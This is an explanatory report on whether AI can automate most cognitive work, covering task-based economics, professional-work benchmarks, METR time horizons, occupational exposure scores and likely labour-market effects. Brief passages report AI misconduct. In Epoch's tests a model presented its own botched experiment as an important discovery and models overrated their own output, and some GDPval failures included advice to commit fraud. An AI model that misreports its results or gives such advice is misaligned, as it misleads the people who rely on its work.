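# Could AI automate most cognitive work, and how would labour markets adjust?

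## What is cognitive work, and what would automating it mean?

Cognitive work is paid work that people do mainly with knowledge, reasoning and communication, such as closing a company's books or answering customers' emails. Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text that produce text, computer code or analysis on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, they have become able to do a growing share of cognitive work. Economists and AI companies disagree about how much of this work such systems will take over, how fast, and what would then happen to the people who do it for a living.

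Official statistics have no category called cognitive work, so economists count the occupations in which it dominates. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) do this in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They count twelve of the 22 major groups in the US government's classification of civilian jobs as cognitive: management; business and finance; computing and mathematics; architecture and engineering; the sciences; community and social service; law; education; arts and media; health-care practitioners and technicians; sales; and office and administrative support. Those groups included 62.4 percent of US employees in 2025, roughly 100 million people. The other ten include construction, cooking, cleaning, farming, factory production and transport.

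The classification oddly counts nurses, surgeons and supermarket cashiers as cognitive workers, but not airline pilots, air traffic controllers or police detectives. Korinek and colleagues concede that any two-way split simplifies, since many occupations involve some cognitive work. The 62.4 percent figure therefore counts people in certain occupations. The share of working hours those people spend thinking, reading and writing is smaller and has not been measured. Software developers spend nearly all their time on these tasks, while nurses spend most of theirs on other work.

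Employers' total pay for this work is easier to estimate. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, which economists call the labour share, and the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software, receive the rest. If the 62.4 percent of workers in cognitive occupations earned the same on average as other workers, their pay would be 0.60 × 0.624, or about 37 percent of national income. That is about $11 trillion a year in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. The true total is higher because managers and professionals earn more than the average worker.

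AI companies use much larger numbers. In August 2026, Dina (*Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its market was worth over $30 trillion. That is more than US employers pay all their workers, so the figure must be worldwide, and it counts wages, not software sales. Alex Brunicki, co-founder of the investment firm Backed VC, told Fortune (2026) that if a product does a person's work from end to end, its market is essentially "the labor market for that work output".

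Such a figure may be a reasonable estimate of what people earn, but it is more than any seller would take in. An employer who had to pay as much for the AI as for the worker would have little reason to switch, and competition between AI companies pushes the price down further, towards the cost of the computing. The seller also has a motive to claim a large market, because it helps to justify a high share price. Dina lists earlier examples, including Uber, which claimed a market of $6 trillion, and the office-rental company WeWork, which claimed $3 trillion and went bankrupt in 2023. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with which the company registered its shares for sale in October, carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", so estimates of market size in a prospectus are the seller's own.

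Current spending is tiny compared with these sums. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and that those customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter of 2026. It also quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who estimates the world's yearly spending on business software, excluding China, at almost $1.5 trillion. The $30 trillion figure is about twenty times that. Bajarin sees the gap as a sign that the market is at an early stage, but it is equally consistent with a market that never gets close to the claimed size.

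### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists divide each occupation into tasks, or types of work within a job, because AI does not take over a whole occupation at once. Korinek and colleagues give the example of reviewing contracts, and call each performance of a task, such as reviewing one particular contract, an instance. In their account, firms adopt AI instance by instance, so a firm may review some contracts with AI and others without it.

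A paralegal's job, preparing legal work under a lawyer's supervision, is a bundle of very different tasks. The hours below are invented, but the tasks are typical.

| Task | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Reviewing contracts and other documents | 14 |
| Drafting letters, forms and routine court papers | 8 |
| Finding and summarising cases and statutes | 6 |
| Filing papers with courts and tracking deadlines | 5 |
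| Interviewing clients and witnesses, and chasing them for documents | 5 |
| Preparing exhibits and helping at hearings | 2 |

The top three rows, 28 of the 40 hours, consist of reading and writing. The rest involves court procedures, other people and physical objects.

AI can augment or automate any of these tasks. Augmentation means a worker still does the task, but faster or better. Automation means an AI system does it outright. Suppose a contract review takes a paralegal two hours and costs the firm $80. If AI marks the unusual clauses and the paralegal reads only those, the review might take one hour and cost $40. If an AI system instead reviews the contract and its report goes straight to the lawyer, the review might also cost $40, all of it for the software and the lawyer's extra checking. The firm saves the same amount either way, but automation leaves the paralegal with no pay from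 the contract.

Productivity figures cannot show how AI is affecting workers. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the productivity gain depends, to a first approximation, on how far the cost of each instance falls, and not on the split between automation and augmentation. The split does affect who receives the gain. The model also assumes that the technology fixes this split, but real firms have some choice. A law firm, for example, can use the same software to help a paralegal draft documents or to draft them in the paralegal's place.

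### What earlier computers took over

Automation of cognitive work is not new. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, gives the standard account of the earlier wave. It describes how computers replaced people in routine tasks, meaning tasks that follow explicit rules. These included mental work such as bookkeeping, calculation and the simpler work of bank tellers, and physical work such as sorting and repetitive assembly. Nobody could write down the rules for non-routine mental tasks such as medical diagnosis, persuasion and management, so computers helped the people who did them and raised demand for their work. Computers had little effect on non-routine physical work such as cleaning and truck driving.

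The three economists tracked the tasks that made up American jobs from 1960 to 1998. Routine work shrank while non-routine analysis and dealing with people grew, and the change was greatest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. Much of this happened within occupations. Secretaries, for example, typed and filed less and organised more at the end of the period than at the start.

Legal writing was on their list of tasks that computers would help with but not replace, and for a long time that was right. Software took over the paralegal's retyping, indexing and deadline calendar, but programmers could not write instructions that captured an experienced reader's sense that an indemnity clause looks wrong. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, had described the general difficulty in the 1960s when he wrote that people know more than they can tell.

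Computers are no longer limited to tasks whose procedure someone can spell out, because language models don't have to be told the rules. Developers train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further on examples and on judgements of its answers. In the process, the model picks up regularities that no lawyer or programmer ever stated, including what ordinary indemnity clauses look like.

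Other supposed limits have moved as well. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne named three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation of physical objects, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Language models now write, design and hold conversations, which weakens the last two bottlenecks far more than the first. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid advances in robotics out of their model, and largely for that reason do not extend it beyond 2030. The ranking of tasks by how hard they are to automate has thus partly reversed since 2003, and drafting a legal memo is now easier to automate than cleaning the office. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) makes the same point about junior office jobs, where AI can now do most of the routine research, analysis and writing.

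### Four claims in one sentence

People who predict that AI will automate most cognitive work are usually making four claims at once:

1. AI can do the tasks to the standard that employers need.
2. Using AI costs less than paying a person, with the cost of checking and of mistakes included.
3. Employers actually use it.
4. People are then no longer needed for the work.

Each of these can be true while the next is false, and the paralegal's job shows how.

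Whether a task is automated depends on cost as well as capability. Suppose an AI system reviews contracts as accurately as a paralegal and costs $2 a contract to run. The lawyer who signs off the work remains liable for it and does not yet trust the system. If that means an extra half hour of checking at $200 an hour, the AI review costs $102, against $80 for the paralegal's, so the paralegal keeps the task. If the extra checking fell to ten minutes, the AI review would cost about $35, with no change in what the AI can do.

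Even at $35 the firm may carry on as before. Some clients forbid it to send their documents to an outside company, and a firm that bills for each hour of paralegal time would lose income by finishing the review in seconds. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, gives a similar caution about its own index, which compares what each job demands with what AI can do. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* reports that the index measures potential exposure, and that actual displacement (the loss of demand for workers when machines take over their tasks) also depends on adoption costs, organisational capacity, regulation and social choice. The gap between what AI could do and what firms used it for was large in 2026. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from the assumption that in the middle of that year AI affected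 14 percent of the economy's tasks and firms used it on 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, which comes to 1.4 percent of all work.

Suppose the firm does hand over all the reading and writing. Its four paralegals work 160 hours a week in total, and the AI takes over 112 of them. The remaining 48 hours are a little more than one person's job, so with the same number of clients the firm could let two or three paralegals go. But the firm's services would also be cheaper to provide. If lower fees bring in three times as many cases, the interviews, filings and hearings grow to 144 hours, enough for nearly four paralegals again. Whether demand grows that much depends on the service. A company that signs twenty leases a year will not sign sixty because reviewing them has become cheaper, but people who could never afford a lawyer might start to use one. The firm may also need someone for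 new work, such as checking the AI's reviews. Extra cases would preserve the paralegals' jobs only as long as AI does not take over the interviews, filings and hearings too.

The four claims need different evidence. A test in which AI matches professionals is evidence about capability, a survey of firms is evidence about use, and only records of jobs and pay are evidence about whether people are still needed. A market estimate of $30 trillion depends on the first three claims being true nearly everywhere, and on the AI's seller collecting what the workers used to earn.

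"Most" means more than half, which is also a high bar. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

### Where lost work shows up

When a paralegal loses their job, the effect on labour statistics depends on what they do next. The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job, and the labour force participation rate is the share of all adults who are in the labour force. A paralegal who searches for six months raises the unemployment rate during that time. One who gives up and retires early lowers the participation rate and is no longer counted as unemployed, so the unemployment rate falls. One who becomes a care assistant at two-thirds of the old salary changes neither rate, and the loss shows up only in pay data.

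The labour share can fall even when the gain from automation is slight. If a firm spends $75 on an AI system to review a contract instead of $80 on a paralegal's time, the economy saves $5 but paralegals lose $80 of pay, most of which goes to the owners of the software and computers. Korinek and colleagues stress that the whole wage bill for each automated instance of a task moves to capital, however small the saving. Workers as a group recover the money only if the savings create enough demand for other work that people still do.

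## How much professional work can AI already do?

AI can take over a task only if its work meets the standard employers need, and tests of this in 2026 gave very different results. In an OpenAI test, one model matched or beat experienced professionals on more than four in five office tasks. The research group Epoch AI gave the strongest models tasks from its own daily work, and they fell short of its staff's standard on every one. The tests differ in what the AI is given, how long the tasks are, and who judges the results.

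### Comparing AI's work with a professional's

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request and any files the worker would need, and calls for a product such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a spreadsheet. Another professional from the same occupation compares the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and judges which is better or whether they are equally good.

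In the first round, in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which matched or beat the human version in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI then reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so the human version beat GPT-5.4 in about one comparison in six. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50 percent.

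The score does not measure how bad the losing versions were. Graders most often described GPT-5's failures as acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. They rated about 3 percent of the failures catastrophic, including wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. An employer can tolerate the weaker drafts, but one catastrophic draft may cost more than all the others saved.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own test has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, finance and law. That suits comparisons of the newest models, but GDPval is better for judging whether AI could do most cognitive work because its sample resembles the economy. Kan and colleagues also point out that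 many tasks are already not valuable enough to justify paying for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model in late 2026.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a broader test with less demanding standards. It took more than 3,000 tasks from the US Labor Department's descriptions of occupations, keeping only those that a text model could attempt. Workers from the relevant jobs gave more than 17,000 ratings of AI output. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, the estimated share of output that was at least minimally sufficient rose from about 50 percent in mid-2024 to about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The share is lower when the standard is average human quality or better, which AI met on about half of such tasks, according to the summary of the MIT result in *How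 exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026).

The MIT team found that AI was improving on a wide range of tasks at once rather than suddenly mastering a few. If the trend continued, models would succeed at most text tasks 80 to 95 percent of the time by 2029, still judged by whether the work was minimally sufficient. These percentages exclude tasks that need more than text, so they are not shares of all cognitive work.

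### Whole projects and one employer's own tasks

A paid project is harder to complete than a clearly specified task. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. On average, a project had taken the freelancer about 29 hours and earned them roughly $630. The AI systems received the same briefs and files, and graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results as commissioned work.

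The best system at publication, in October 2025, completed only 2.5 percent of the projects acceptably (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, *AI Exposure Scores*, 2026). One client wanted an interactive dashboard of World Happiness Report data, and The Washington Post (2026) found that the AI versions looked adequate at first glance. Jason Hausenloy, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs in the economy".

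That was a fair reading of the results in January 2026, but the systems tested are now several generations old. The index also leans heavily towards design, video and three-dimensional models, and includes few of the reports, emails and forms that fill most office jobs. The 2.5 percent is therefore a baseline for measuring progress on this kind of project, but a poor estimate of how much office work AI can do now.

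Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against a list of points they would expect an employee's work to satisfy. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65 percent of the points on average.

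*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round, from November, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although they are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor's work in analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the main finding. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so they are poor judges of when a job is finished.

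Fable 5.2's average of 82 percent does not mean it could do 82 percent of Epoch's work, because the models may be earning the easier points, as Hong and colleagues point out. In October, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. Every result would have gone back for revision if an employee had handed it in. Many human drafts go back for revision too, so this standard is stricter than a comparison with an average employee's typical work.

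The models' total failure on the test is also partly due to how Epoch selects its tasks. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. If Epoch removes each task as models master it, models will keep failing most of the remaining tasks even as they take over more of Epoch's work.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

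METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, which they called the 50 percent time horizon. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt them all. A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the staff fit a curve to that fall:

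p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task, t is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and b sets how steeply p falls as t increases. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

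A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, though it may finish them in a fraction of that time. This holds only for tasks that resemble METR's, which are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. An employee's 27 hours usually include meetings, earlier decisions that people only partly remember, and requests that change partway through.

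A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for paid work. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. If success fell with task length in the same way for a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours, its 80 percent horizon would be about two and a half hours. The newest models' success rates may fall faster or more slowly than this.

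METR's figures for long tasks are uncertain, partly because few people have done the tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January version of METR's test, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally. METR's November tasks were meant to address this problem by including many that take people much longer.

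The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. However, equal doublings may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

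It is unclear whether the trend carries over to other work. The November update also included tasks that need judgement, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The article also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

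Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons are far shorter inside companies. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own research work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, which converts a general benchmark index into hours and is not METR's own measurement. The direction of the gap is still believable, because OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on easier tasks with checkable answers.

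### Diagnosis as a test of judgement

Medical diagnosis requires expert judgement, but researchers can score it because doctors often learn the right answer later. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that the company published in *Science* in October. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis.

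MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36 percent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison because a generalist would normally call in a specialist for the journal's cases. Unlike many real patients, the simulated patients answered every question clearly and never needed to be examined, reassured or persuaded to take a test.

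Those limits matter for replacing a physician, but they do little to weaken the result on diagnosis. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane listed medical diagnosis among the tasks that computers would help people with but not take over. A system that beats physicians by more than 30 percentage points on ordinary emergency cases does much more than help with that part of the job. Yet models from the same period as that system produced cluttered charts for Epoch AI. Making a clear chart is much easier for people than diagnosing a patient, so how hard a task is for people is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for AI.

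### Why the results disagree

How much professional work AI can do depends a lot on what it receives at the start. A GDPval task comes as a complete request with the right files attached. In most jobs, the files are incomplete or contradict each other, and working out what the client needs is part of the work. *DAYJOB* (2026), from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, tests AI systems on this problem with 50 simulated tax assignments containing 1,789 files in total.

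In one assignment, a client called Anna had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US home sellers can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI system correctly told Anna that she would qualify on either date, but didn't mention that she would lose the tax break around the end of August 2027, which could matter a great deal if the sale fell through and she had to start again. The system would have received full marks on a test that scored only its answer to her question.

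When answers can be checked automatically, it is easier both to test AI on a task and to train it to do the task. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt a problem many times and adjust it towards the attempts that pass an automatic check. Software can check whether a program runs or a sum is right, but it can't reliably check whether a chart makes its point. Epoch AI found signs that progress had sped up, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks without such checks may not have seen the same acceleration.

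Errors of judgement can also look like competent work. In Epoch's October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. Every number in such a report could be accurate, and a reader would have to understand the experiment to see that the conclusion was wrong.

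How long a task takes a person explains less than one might expect about whether AI can do it. The best models METR tested complete half of tasks that take a person 27 hours, while the systems in the Remote Labor Index failed nearly all of its projects, half of which had taken freelancers under 12 hours. The two results are a year of AI progress apart, but the tasks also differ in file format and in the need to satisfy a client's taste. Length matters most when the work has many steps and nobody corrects errors along the way.

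The rest of the disagreement comes from different standards for acceptable work. A model does well in GDPval if it matches one professional's attempt, which may itself have flaws. The MIT raters accepted work that was barely sufficient. Epoch requires everything it would expect from an employee, while work on METR's tasks mostly has to pass automated checks. An insurer sending routine letters might accept the MIT standard, but a law firm filing a court document would want something closer to Epoch's. The same model can therefore be good enough for one employer but not for another, even on much the same task.

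### When is an unreliable draft worth having?

AI does not have to be right every time to save work, because a person can check its drafts. Suppose a task takes a worker H hours, checking the AI's draft takes R hours, and the draft is usable with probability p. If it is not usable, the worker throws it away and does the task from scratch. The expected time with AI is

R + (1 − p) × H

and it beats H hours whenever p is greater than R/H. With H = 7, R = 1 and p = 0.5, the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours instead of 7. In this example AI saves time even if only one draft in five is usable, since the threshold is 1/7, or about 14 percent. If checking took five hours, as it might when the reviewer has to trace every figure back to its source, the threshold would rise to 71 percent.

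In GDPval, professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one, so starting from an AI draft saves time only if more than 27 percent of drafts are usable. GPT-5 matched or beat the professional in about 39 percent of comparisons. If that share of drafts were usable, the expected time would fall to about 355 minutes, a saving of 12 percent. If 83 percent were usable, it would fall to about 178 minutes, a saving of 56 percent. The saving grows nearly fivefold while the success rate roughly doubles because, at 39 percent, the 109 minutes of review use up most of the roughly 158 minutes that usable drafts save.

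The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every bad draft. If one bad draft in ten slips through in the seven-hour example, and repairing the damage takes 40 hours, the expected time rises to 6.15 hours: 1 hour of checking, 0.45 × 7 hours of redoing rejected drafts, and 0.05 × 40 hours of repairs. That removes most of the saving, and if repairs took 60 hours, using AI would be slower than working without it. The rare catastrophic failures in GDPval therefore matter more than the common mediocre ones.

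As long as someone reviews the output, even a perfect model leaves the worker with R hours of checking. During this stage AI augments the worker, and the job shrinks but doesn't disappear. Automation begins when the employer trusts the output enough to stop reviewing it, which depends less on the average success rate than on how often and how badly the work goes wrong.

Reliability is harder to achieve when a job has many steps. If an AI system gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and one mistake spoils the job, it will complete a ten-step job only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). To complete the job 95 percent of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5 percent of the time. Mistakes matter less when the worker can notice and fix them, as a programmer does when a test fails, but an email to the wrong client or a missed deadline can't be undone.

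The ORGWorld benchmark tests AI agents on simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20 percent. If each day were an independent trial, even Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week only about one week in six.

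## Which occupations and industries are affected first?

An AI system that completes a simulated working week about one time in six can take over single tasks, but not yet a whole job. It should therefore first affect the occupations with the most tasks it can do. Economists estimate which occupations these are with exposure scores, which measure how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. A high score does not predict job loss, because it does not account for how employers and customers respond.

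### Three ways to score an occupation

Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes about 900 occupations by the tasks workers do and the abilities they need. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built their 2021 index on the abilities. They took a list of AI applications, such as image recognition, and had people rate how closely each one relates to each of 52 abilities, such as written comprehension or finger dexterity. Those ratings combine into one number per ability, R. An occupation's score is the average of R across its abilities, where an ability counts for more if it is important to the job (I, rated out of 5) and if the job needs a high level of it (L, rated out of 7). Sartor and colleagues, who reuse the method for robots, write the average as:

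score = Σ [R × (I/5) × (L/7)] ÷ Σ [(I/5) × (L/7)]

A hypothetical job needs only two abilities. Written comprehension has R = 0.9, importance 4 and level 5, so its weight is 0.57. Finger dexterity has R = 0.1, importance 2 and level 2, so its weight is 0.11. The job's score is the weighted average, 0.77, which is close to the 0.9 for written comprehension alone. The method measures how much a job relies on abilities that resemble AI's, but not whether AI can do any particular task in that job.

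In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, had human raters and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each work task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. The average across an occupation's tasks is called β (beta). A β of 0.5 can mean that the model alone could halve the time on half of the tasks, or that every task would need additional software. Lund and colleagues report that, by this measure, 80 percent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent have at least half.

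Neither method uses records of what people do with AI. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report for Anthropic, adds such records to produce a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if it is feasible under Eloundou's ratings (0.5 or 1) and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. The threshold is 100 observations, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), an MIT audit of exposure measures. A task that people hand over to Claude entirely gets a weight of 1, one where Claude only assists gets 0.5, and a mixture of the two falls in between. An occupation's score is the average of these weights, in proportion to the working time each task takes.

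### Scoring a paralegal by hand

The paralegal's invented 40-hour week shows how β and observed exposure come apart. The ratings below are illustrative too.

| Task | Hours | β rating | Hours × β | Observed weight | Hours × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing contracts and other documents | 14 | 0.5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Drafting letters, forms and court papers | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Finding and summarising cases | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
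| Filing papers and tracking deadlines | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Interviewing clients and witnesses | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing exhibits, helping at hearings | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | | 20.5 | | 9 |

β is 20.5/40, or 0.51. Contract review and case research get only half credit because Eloundou's raters had to imagine a model that could read no more than 2,000 words and knew no recent facts. Observed exposure is 9/40, or about 0.23. The drafting weight of 0.75 assumes that half of the use hands over the whole letter and half only helps with it (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5). Contract review gets zero on the assumption that the firm does it with specialised legal software, which leaves no trace in Claude's records.

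The hand score is close to the published β for paralegals, which is 0.53. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer AI models rate every task again, assuming a system that can browse the web and use ordinary office software, and paralegals score 0.86 on their main index. Raising contract review and case research to 1 in the table would lift the score to 0.76.

### Desk work at the top, kitchens at the bottom

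Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67 percent. The list published by thetimes.gr (2026) also includes market research analysts and marketing specialists (64.8 percent), sales representatives in wholesale and manufacturing (62.8 percent) and financial analysts (57.2 percent). About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and dishwashers, score zero because their tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's records to count.

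Even in the highest-ranked occupations, use is far below what is feasible according to Eloundou's ratings. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94 percent of the tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which gives half weight to tasks where Claude only assists. If people used Claude for every feasible task in computing but always as an assistant, coverage would be about 47 percent. Coverage of 33 percent therefore means that people were using Claude for somewhere between a third and two-thirds of the work.

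In office and administrative work, 90 percent of tasks are feasible for AI. No office occupation has higher coverage than the programmers' 75 percent, and most have much less, so the group's average is well below 90 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest several causes for such gaps, including limits of the models, legal constraints, missing software and the need for a person to verify the output. Their records come from only one company and date from August and November 2025, before the 2026 models were released, so their figures are a low estimate of how much people use AI now.

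Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, asked a representative sample of US workers which of their job's ten main tasks they do and which of those they use AI for. Use was highest in management, business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services and manual work. The broad order in the Claude data therefore doesn't come from who uses Claude. Within most occupations, though, fewer than half of the workers used AI at all.

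### Why software and customer service lead

One explanation for why some occupations are affected first is that their results are easy to check. This fits software, because automated tests catch many mistakes. In law, a person has to read what the AI wrote, which is slow. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. But the explanation doesn't fit customer service, which ranks second, because no automatic test can tell a company whether it answered an angry customer well.

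Another explanation is that the work already arrives in digital form. Code, customer emails and order forms are on a computer before anyone starts on them, while a broken motorcycle is not. This accounts for the zeros at the bottom of the ranking but not for law, since contracts, statutes and case files are digital too. It explains medicine better, because patients have to be examined even though their records are digital. When Mouchel and colleagues' models re-rated the tasks, general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, while legal occupations as a group rose from 0.49 to 0.60.

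The difficulty of undoing errors best explains both laggards. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of the code, and a shop can apologise and send a refund, but nobody can take back a missed court deadline or a wrong dose. For example, Eloundou's raters judged that a language model alone could halve the time it takes to authorise drug refills, yet Massenkoff and McCrory never observed Claude doing it. Bick and colleagues also found little use in some work that involves care or safety, and suggest that liability may be a reason. Financial analysts fit this explanation even though a bad recommendation can lose millions, because an analyst's report is a draft for someone else's decision, and a colleague can still catch the mistake before any money moves.

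Law's lag is partly an artefact of Claude's records. Mouchel and colleagues point out that the records miss the specialised services legal professionals rely on, which is also why the paralegal's contract review scored zero. The records tend to exaggerate software's lead, because programmers are especially heavy users of Claude. But the lead is real, since Bick and colleagues' survey also puts computing near the top.

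The survey matches exposure scores less closely for customer service, because clerical workers use AI less than predicted. Bick and colleagues attribute this to modest technical skills and to rules on compliance and privacy. The survey could also miss automation. Massenkoff and McCrory find that customer service tasks increasingly appear in traffic from companies' own software, which sends requests straight to the model. When software answers a customer this way, no employee uses AI, so the survey doesn't record it.

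### Industries, pay and countries

An industry's exposure is the average score of its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each. Insurance, accounting, law and software therefore score high, while farming, construction and restaurants score low. The average can hide highly exposed jobs in an industry like health care. A clinic with a quarter of its staff in billing jobs that score 0.8 and the rest in care jobs that score 0.1 would score only 0.28, even if AI transformed the billing office.

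Exposure to language models rises with pay, unlike exposure to most earlier machines. Massenkoff and McCrory used survey data from just before ChatGPT's release in 2022 to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30 percent who had none. The exposed group earned 47 percent more on average, and its share of women was 16 percentage points higher. In that group, 17.4 percent had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed group. Within the exposed group, programmers and financial analysts earn far more than customer service staff and data entry keyers, who have fewer savings and qualifications to fall back on.

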